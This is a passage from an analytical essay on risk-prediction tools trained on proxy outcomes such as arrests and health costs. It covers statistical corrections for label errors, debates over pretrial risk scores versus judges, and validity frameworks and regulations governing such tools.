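| Model | Log score | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on diagnoses, without insurance | −0.333 | 85.8% | 57.4% |
| Trained on diagnoses, with insurance | −0.333 | 85.8% | 57.3% |
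| Measurement model | −0.324 | 86.2% | 58.5% |
| Trained on true disease status | −0.324 | 86.1% | 58.9% |

The measurement model did about as well as one trained on the true outcome. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because predicting that no one has diabetes would be right about 86% of the time, so the seemingly tiny gains in accuracy matter less than the improvement in calibration. The measurement model's predicted risks closely matched the real rates for insured and uninsured people, whereas both models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk.

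This was a favourable case, because the outside figures came from the same country and roughly the same years as the survey. Mikhaeil and colleagues are much less hopeful about crime. They applied a similar model to the simulated example of neighbourhoods and arrests, in which a neighbourhood can affect arrests through policing or through behaviour. Arrest data reveal only the total,

α + βγ

where α is the effect of policing, β the link between neighbourhood and behaviour, and γ the effect of behaviour on arrests. A total of 0.4 fits a policing effect of 0.4 and no link with behaviour. It fits a policing effect of 0.32 equally well, if β is 0.2 and γ is 0.4.

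With nearly correct priors for β and γ, the model predicted behaviour about as well as one trained on behaviour itself. Wrong values for either made it less accurate, and a wrong β also brought back systematic errors between neighbourhoods. A developer who doesn't know the right values can still try a range and see how much the scores change, which an ordinary regression on arrests does not allow.

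### Correcting label errors and treatment effects together

The diabetes model assumes that the decision the score informs does not affect the outcome. When the decision does affect it, the recording errors may depend on the decision too, as *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* found for health costs. Among patients with few chronic conditions, 64% of those in the care programme had high costs, compared with 37% of those outside it. Among patients with many conditions, 13% of those in the programme had low costs, compared with 39% of those outside it. Closer medical attention may raise costs at any level of illness, although doctors could also have enrolled patients who were already expensive. Only 452 of the 48,784 patients were enrolled, so error rates for the whole population are almost useless for estimating theirs.

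The study's method therefore uses separate error rates for treated and untreated people. For the untreated, d₀ is the detection rate and f₀ is the rate of false records. The inputs are the features, past decisions and recorded outcomes. The developer first estimates d₀ and f₀, then estimates each person's chance of going untreated, and finally trains a model on the untreated cases, weighted by that chance as before. The model estimates each person's true risk without treatment.

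The training step corrects the labels by changing the penalty for a wrong prediction. Let L₁ be the usual penalty when the event happened and L₀ the penalty when it did not. The method replaces them with

recorded event: ((1 − f₀)L₁ − (1 − d₀)L₀) / (d₀ − f₀)

no recorded event: (d₀L₀ − f₀L₁) / (d₀ − f₀)

Let L₁ be the penalty for a prediction if the person reoffends, and L₀ the penalty if they don't. With a detection rate of 50% and no false records, the corrected penalty is 2L₁ − L₀ for a person recorded as reoffending and L₀ for anyone else. Suppose that 40 of 100 similar people reoffend and the records show 20 of them. If all 100 receive the same prediction, the total corrected penalty is 20(2L₁ − L₀) + 80L₀ = 40L₁ + 60L₀, the same as correct records would give.

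To find the error rates, the developer needs two of three facts about true risk, which the study calls anchors. The first is that some people have no risk, in which case the lowest recorded risk must equal f₀. The second is that some people are certain to have the outcome, in which case the highest recorded risk must equal d₀. The third is the average true risk, taken from outside research. For example, if some people have no risk and the lowest recorded risk is 2%, then f₀ is 2%. If the average recorded risk is 21.2% and the average true risk is 40%, d₀ must then be 50%.

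If the anchor is wrong, the correction will be wrong too. Suppose the people at greatest risk in this example have an 85% chance of the outcome, which makes their recorded risk 42.8%. A developer who believes they are certain to have the outcome will take 42.8% as the detection rate and estimate the average true risk at 47%, when it is actually 40%.

The study tested the method on simulated data, where the true outcomes were known and the anchors held exactly. The table shows how accurately each model predicted the true outcome without treatment, at different rates of error in the untreated records.

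| False records | Missed events | Corrects for treatment only | Perfect labels, ignores treatment | Corrects for both, error rates known | Corrects for both, error rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 51% | 62% | 74% | 69% |
| 10% | 30% | 68% | 61% | 73% | 66% |
| 20% | 20% | 75% | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | 68% | 61% | 74% | 68% |
| 40% | 0% | 62% | 61% | 75% | 65% |

A model trained on the true outcomes without treatment reached 77%. The full correction came close to this when it used the real error rates. With estimated rates, the first and last rows were the only ones where it clearly did better than the model that ignored label errors. All the errors in those two rows ran in one direction. When errors were balanced at 20%, leaving the labels uncorrected worked better, which fits the earlier result about a cut-off of 50%. Arrest records miss many offences, so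 they are more like the first row.

The study also tested the method on data from two randomized trials, a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon and a job training programme, after adding known errors to the outcomes. With the real error rates, the method estimated the average effect of treatment about as well as a model with the correct outcomes. With estimated error rates, it did well when the anchors were the lowest and average risks, but badly when they included the highest risk. Nobody in the Oregon data was certain to get a new diagnosis, and the highest estimated risk was about 85%. The researchers could discover this only because they had the true outcomes.

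Besides the anchors, a developer must assume that error rates are the same for everyone who received the same treatment. This is false for arrests, as the Memphis and Nashville examples show. According to the study, its method could be combined with others that let error rates vary by group, but each group would need its own anchors. The method also relies on conditional ignorability, as do the simpler ways of learning from untreated cases.

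### Labels that come from human judgement

Some outcomes are opinions, such as a supervisor's review or an admissions officer's score. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a framework from April 2026, treats each opinion as a measurement. For rater i, case j and occasion t, the label is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the right answer, βⱼ the error that comes from a difficult case, ρᵢ the rater's lasting habits and σᵢⱼₜ a passing lapse, such as one caused by tiredness. For categories, the same sum determines the probability of a correct label. The framework also allows raters to have different but equally legitimate ideas of the right answer, by adding a personal term δᵢⱼ to μⱼ.

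The method requires several raters to judge the same cases, ideally more than once. The analyst then fits a regression that divides the variation in the labels among cases, raters and occasions, which shows where the disagreement comes from. If difficult cases cause most of it, clearer instructions may help. If raters differ consistently in how they understand the question, averaging their answers could hide a real dispute about the construct.

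The researchers tried this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged whether the collected labels and explanations made sense, without knowing whose they were. When an error was defined as departing from the consensus, cases varied more (standard deviation 0.74) than raters (0.30). When it was defined as rejecting one's own earlier answer, raters varied far more (1.19) than cases (0.05).

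The researchers conclude that the disagreement reflects individual points of view more than errors around a single truth. Their final test supports this only weakly. If they are right, then by their own criterion the variance between label writers, and between particular pairs of writers and judges, should be much larger than the variance between cases. The variances were 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for cases. The largest, 1.16, was between the four judges, which could simply mean that some were stricter than others.

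The identification problem arises here too, because μⱼ and βⱼ both belong to the case, so labels alone can't separate the right answer from an error that every rater makes. If all the admissions officers give an applicant 14 points, she may deserve 14, or she may deserve 16 and have lost two points to a prejudice they share. In the second case, the consensus, which the study used as the right answer in its first analysis, would be wrong. Separating the raters' habits from passing lapses also requires repeated judgements, but many official files contain only one decision by one person.

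## Whether scores built on proxies should be used

A court that can't correct its arrest records still has to decide whether to release a person. If the judge ignores the person's risk score, she will predict their behaviour herself, from much the same file. Defenders of risk scores start from this point. *The accuracy, equity, and jurisprudence of criminal risk assessment* (Goel, Shroff and colleagues) notes that many jurisdictions still base pretrial and post-conviction decisions on unaided judgement. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) accepts that algorithms will make errors and produce some unfairness, and asks only whether a tool is more accurate and fairer than current practice.

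### Scores against judges

Much of the evidence favours the scores. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, cites a review of tools used in American parole and probation, which found "overwhelming evidence" that structured assessments are more accurate and reliable than unstructured ones. Judges may give too much weight to the current charge or to cases they remember. They may also not know why they think someone is a bad risk, whereas outsiders can examine most formulas. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people predicted less accurately than a risk tool even after seeing its prediction.

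Actuarial tools do not always predict better than people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted about as well as COMPAS. A simple formula with two features also did about as well. Mayson calls the evidence for actuarial prediction "not watertight", because much depends on the algorithm and how courts use it.

Some defenders of risk assessment tools compare them with cash bail. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019), in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, point out that American jails hold at least half a million people awaiting trial on any given day, many of them only because they can't afford bail. They complain that few of the judges who dislike the tools have suggested an alternative. Green (2018) quotes a 2017 statement by several criminal defence organizations that concerns about racial bias should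 guide how courts use pretrial scores rather than deter courts from using them. In August 2018, however, more than 100 civil rights organizations advised against any pretrial use of the tools.

Green replies in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that the tools don't remove human discretion but create new places for it, and that they are a poor way to challenge the central role of incarceration. Courts' experience supports the point about discretion. *Judging Risk* studied why decision-makers so often fail to use the tools consistently. In Kentucky, Megan Stevenson found that judges in rural, largely White counties responded to the scores differently from judges in urban counties with more Black residents, so the new process disproportionately benefited White defendants. Because judges still make the decisions after a court adopts a tool, a fair test would compare the decisions of judges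 who have seen the scores with those of judges who have not.

### When arrests decide the winner

Studies usually evaluate both judges' decisions and risk scores against official records. Berk and Elzarka, for example, used data on 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area between 2007 and 2015. Of those released, police later arrested 7% of the White offenders and 11% of the Black offenders for a violent crime. The researchers count those releases as mistakes by magistrates, but their measure misses releases followed by an undetected assault.

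Suppose an agency can supervise 100 of 200 people, and the tool and a judge choose entirely different people. Even if no arrests are false, the same arrest figures can be consistent with opposite results.

| | The tool's 100 people | The judge's 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests | 24 | 20 |
| Reoffenders, if police catch 80% of those on the tool's list and 40% of those on the judge's | 30 | 50 |
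| Reoffenders, if police catch 60% of those on the tool's list and 80% of those on the judge's | 40 | 25 |

In both cases, the tool predicts arrests better than the judge does. In the first, the judge identified many more of the people who reoffended, perhaps because she knew which streets police patrol heavily and discounted arrests there. In the second, the tool's lead over the judge is larger for reoffending than for arrests.

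Defenders of these scores can answer that judges have no better access to the truth. Mayson thinks judges usually predict the same events as the tools, and from the same factors, so criminal history brings racial inequality into both sets of predictions. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that scrapping the tool would keep the bias in arrest data out of decisions. But it shows only that judge and tool may share a fault, and a score that predicts arrests better than a judge does could still be a poor guide to crime.

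A judge may also have more than one aim. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes omitted payoff bias, which arises when a tool predicts one outcome but the decision-maker cares about several. For example, a child welfare screener wants to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect. A model that predicts only one of these may serve the two aims together less well than its test results suggest, and comparing the screener with the model on that outcome alone ignores the screener's attention to the other.

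Scores are more consistent than judges, and this advantage doesn't depend on arrests. It has some value to a defendant whose outcome would otherwise vary with the judge he got. But Coston and colleagues point out that a consistent measure can still measure the wrong thing.

Berk and Elzarka's remedy for racial bias depends on how well arrest records reflect offending. They train their algorithm only on White offenders and apply it to everyone, so it treats all offenders as if they were White. Where police arrest Black men more readily, the same number of past arrests suggests less offending by a Black man than by a White one, but the algorithm would treat the two as equally risky. If police were less likely to arrest Black men, as in the FBI's figures for violence, the algorithm would instead underestimate Black men's risk relative to White men's. Berk and Elzarka make further adjustments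 because the two groups have different records, but the algorithm still predicts arrest. They call the result politically acceptable, meaning only that enough of the people with a say might agree to it.

### Prediction from an unequal past

Mayson thinks that the problem comes from prediction itself, which most of this dispute overlooks. All prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past, so if police arrested Black people more often in the past, any accurate forecast of arrests will predict more arrests of Black people. Leaving race out of the formula, equalizing the results or returning the decision to judges would not change that. Judges also forecast from the past, but their picture of it is less precise and nobody can inspect it.

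Mayson separates two explanations for a racial gap in predictions. One is distortion, as when arrests overstate one group's offending. The other is a real difference in how often members of each group commit the crime, which she attributes to poverty and segregation rather than any innate tendency. A developer can in theory remove distortion by choosing a better outcome to predict. If that is impossible, Mayson writes, the enterprise is compromised at its core and "should be abandoned". A real difference would remain under any accurate method, and in that case she wants to change how courts use the prediction.

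Her defence of algorithms therefore depends on the outcome variable. If courts care about serious crime but have no data that fairly represent it, she thinks they have no basis for predicting it, and they should not predict "any arrest" instead because it is easier to measure. She applies this to judges as well as to formulas. Nobody knows how far arrests for violence reflect violence in a given city, so a court that followed her standard would have to give up many forecasts it now makes, with or without a tool.

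Where the data are good enough, Mayson would have courts respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever possible. A wrong score would then do less damage, since an unneeded place in a job programme harms a person less than an unneeded month in jail. But a proxy can still do harm when scores are used only to offer support. The hospital programme that used Impact Pro did just that, and its cost score still led it to pass over sick Black patients. When a high score brings help, the people harmed are those whose scores are too low. Courts can also give some help without a score, such as reminders, which improve attendance and can be sent to everyone.

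Others want the criminal justice system to stop using prediction. Mayson lists several of their reasons without judging them. Bernard Harcourt argues that predictive crime control may do more harm than good, that its racial effects may compound over time, and that its technical appeal can displace moral ideas of justice. Another possible objection is that it is unjust to lock people up for a risk that society unjustly produced. The most radical objection is that crime risk is an incoherent concept, because anyone capable of choosing can choose to obey the law.

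These objections apply equally to a judge who detains someone on a hunch, so abolishing the software would not answer them. Courts would have to stop detaining people for what they might do, and Mayson thinks a return to a system concerned only with guilt for past acts is very unlikely. She wants people who favour that outcome to argue for it openly, rather than pursue it indirectly by demanding a form of equality that no risk score could meet.

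### Two conditions for a risk tool

Partnership on AI, an organization of technology companies, universities and advocacy groups, wrote its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* in response to California's Senate Bill 10. The bill would have required courts to use risk tools in pretrial detention decisions. The report's chapter on data, *Requirement 1*, sets two conditions for a valid tool. Developers need a method for correcting the training data with a second source of truth and a way to tell whether the correction worked. The organization knew of no existing tool that used such methods. Some of its experts opposed the tools altogether because they doubted that anyone could collect enough data to meet the conditions.

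For the first condition, the Partnership suggests reweighting arrests with victim surveys or surveys in which people report their own crimes. Zilka and colleagues scaled up arrests in a similar way for Harris County. Such adjustments could correct the totals, but using the model would still mean assuming that the offenders police missed resemble the ones they caught.

The second condition is much harder to meet. The diabetes model in the previous section met both, because outside research supplied the rates of missed diagnosis and blood tests showed who had the disease. No comparable test shows who has committed a crime. A developer who corrected arrest data with a victim survey could check the result against self-reports, but if the two disagreed, it would be hard to know which was wrong.

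The Partnership acknowledges evidence from Skeem and Lowenkamp that for some crimes in some places, arrest rates and survey-based crime rates are similar across racial groups. It responds that developers should still carry out the correction openly, even where it is small. It also cites a criminologist who thought police figures on bank robbery were probably almost identical to the true number, since banks are well equipped to report robberies. The quality of the proxy varies by crime, and a tool that groups crimes together loses any advantage from the better-recorded ones.

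The Partnership wants courts to record why people miss hearings, so that a tool could separate those who fled from those who had a family emergency or no transport. This would be easier than measuring hidden crime, because a court can at least ask people why they were absent. Tool makers told the Partnership that they lacked consistent data and definitions, so it thinks policymakers may have to supply them.

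### Who has to prove what

Neither side can easily prove its case when the construct is hidden, so whether a score is used may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, place it on developers. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about that person. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and other documents, then examined eight closely, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Impact Pro.

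They raised seven objections. One is the mismatch between target and construct, and others include the limits of prediction, errors that fall unequally on different groups, and the difficulty of contesting a decision. For all 56 combinations of tool and objection, they found what they considered concrete or partial evidence. They concluded that such tools should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. (The abstract of the 2024 version, by Wang and colleagues, is milder and says that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.)

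They make the familiar point that developers measure accuracy and fairness against the target, not the construct. They add that social scientists also use proxies, but usually to study groups, whereas in risk assessment an error in the proxy affects an individual.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy problems need only a good forecast, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case like this among the problems they studied. A judge can't observe all crime as easily as people observe rain, and detaining people may change how much crime they commit, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

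The 56 findings are weaker support for a general presumption than they appear. Wang and colleagues chose tools that were consequential and well documented, so the eight may not represent the other 39. "Partial" evidence also includes their own analysis and studies of similar systems. And the mismatch is much worse for some tools, such as those that use arrests to measure danger, than for others. Wang and colleagues themselves say that the life insurance tool Velogica predicts death or the lapse of a policy. Insurers have good records of both, and both directly affect their costs.

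Wang and colleagues allow for some of this variation. They demand more justification when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden rather than an opportunity. Pretrial detention is an extreme case of all three, while a travel agency's guess about who might want a holiday needs little justification. They also concede that a flawed tool might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. This is close to Berk and Elzarka's comparison with current practice, except that Wang and colleagues would require the developer to supply the evidence.

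Suggested alternatives to scores built on proxies include published rules, such as eligibility by category, and partial lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A hospital with too few places in a care programme could use either. Lotteries don't suit bail, as their proponents acknowledge, because people expect courts to treat similar defendants alike.

### Validity as a minimum

Coston and colleagues argue that agencies should ask whether a prediction is valid before they build anything. They treat validity as one of three minimum requirements for justified use, along with reliability and agreement with the values of the people affected. They place fairness under the last of these and argue that it is hard to assess until validity is settled. An agency that equalizes error rates for predicting arrest still doesn't know whether the error rates for predicting crime are equal.

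They criticize checklists that ask whether a team has completed every step before release, because that wording assumes there will be a release. They propose a structured discussion instead. The agency describes the decision, then states what it would ask an oracle that knew the future. In child welfare, it might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then lists the outcomes it has data on and considers for which people each is likely to differ from the oracle's answer.

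In their example, the available outcomes are re-referral and removal from home, the same two that Allegheny's developers tried. Neither is clearly better, but the agency would at least have written down the weaknesses of each before choosing.

The proposal is a sketch, and Coston and colleagues leave the detailed questions to later work with the people who would use it. It also doesn't settle how much mismatch is too much. They accept that perfect alignment is generally impossible and call the degree of misalignment a central question. They cite the finding that Allegheny's scores also predict hospital visits for injury as an example of evidence for validity. A county could treat that as enough, while a critic could point out that the association was weaker for Black children. (Coston's later statistical test for predicting the wrong thing addresses part of this problem.)

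### Limiting the claim

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) ask what an institution claims to know about a person and whether its evidence supports that claim. They also specify what should happen when it does not.

The main example is an employer that predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer automatically rejects applicants who score low. This involves three claims: that the applicant will probably leave early, that the applicant lacks diligence, and that rejecting such applicants improves recruitment. Accurately predicting when past employees left supports at most the first claim, and only if new applicants resemble the people the company used to hire.

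The employer would have to set out its evidence and assumptions in a document that Mukundan and colleagues call a Validity Case. An assessor could then reach one of four findings. The table adds examples from courts and hospitals.

| Finding | What should follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Restate or withdraw it | "He is dangerous", with no act or period specified |
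| The claim is clear, but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on it | "He has a 40% chance of committing a violent crime", based only on arrests |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use and monitor it | "Police arrest 20% of people with this score within two years", used to plan supervision |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend its use and reconsider past decisions | "These patients need less care", based on predicted cost |

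Mukundan and colleagues state that agreement with arrest records does not establish dangerousness, but they do not conclude that uncertainty rules out every use. If the evidence leaves several possibilities open, the assessor asks whether the same action would be justified under each. An arrest rate of 20%, as in the previous section's example, could mean that 25% or 40% of a group reoffended. A court that offered drug treatment to anyone with a risk above 20% could act without knowing which figure is right, since both exceed the threshold. If the court instead detained anyone with a risk above 30%, it would need to know, because only the higher figure would justify detention.

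This is a more useful rule than a general demand for validity, because it ties the amount of evidence required to the decision. It also prevents an institution from shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, who can't prove that he lacks a hidden trait. The standard can be met. Mukundan and colleagues point to software that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease produces visible signs, and researchers could check the software's results against specialists' readings. That evidence supports using the software for detection, but not every treatment decision that might follow.

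The framework applies equally to interviews and other human methods, so an agency can't avoid it by switching off the software. Nobody has yet shown that it works. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a completed template proves nothing, and say that researchers still need to test whether assessors would reach consistent findings and whether decisions would improve.

### What the rules require

Most existing rules concern accuracy, bias or the handling of personal data. Europe's data protection law requires accurate records, but a man with an accurate arrest record may still object to what a court infers from it. The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating such inferences. According to Mukundan and colleagues, Article 10(2)(d) covers the assumptions that developers of high-risk systems make about what their data measure and represent. Treating arrest as reoffending is one such assumption. They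 say the Act does not specify which outcome to use or how much evidence the assumption needs.

The Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does so partly because emotion is a hard construct to infer, and its preamble cites the scientific limitations of such systems.

The most explicit American guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary, so a court or county can ignore it. The framework recommends that organizations demonstrate validity before deployment. Its accompanying playbook distinguishes construct validity from other kinds and discusses proxies for attributes such as honesty and "hireability". In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court found the use of risk assessment at sentencing constitutional. The federal health rule described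 earlier focuses on a tool's inputs, and the disclosure rule that might have revealed a poor target ends in late December 2026.

Since 2019, Canada has required its government agencies to assess the impact of their algorithms. Coston and colleagues think a thorough assessment would probably have to consider validity. They found that Britain's Data Ethics Framework, a self-assessment for government projects, did not address proxy outcomes.

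Operators therefore have considerable freedom in how they describe their scores, and some claim to predict more than others do. The PSA's main score is labeled "new criminal arrest", which is the proxy, whereas Britain's Department for Work and Pensions describes its scores as the likelihood of fraud, and Allegheny County describes its scores as the likelihood of harm. If the Allegheny model still predicts removal by a judge, the county could correct its description without collecting new data.
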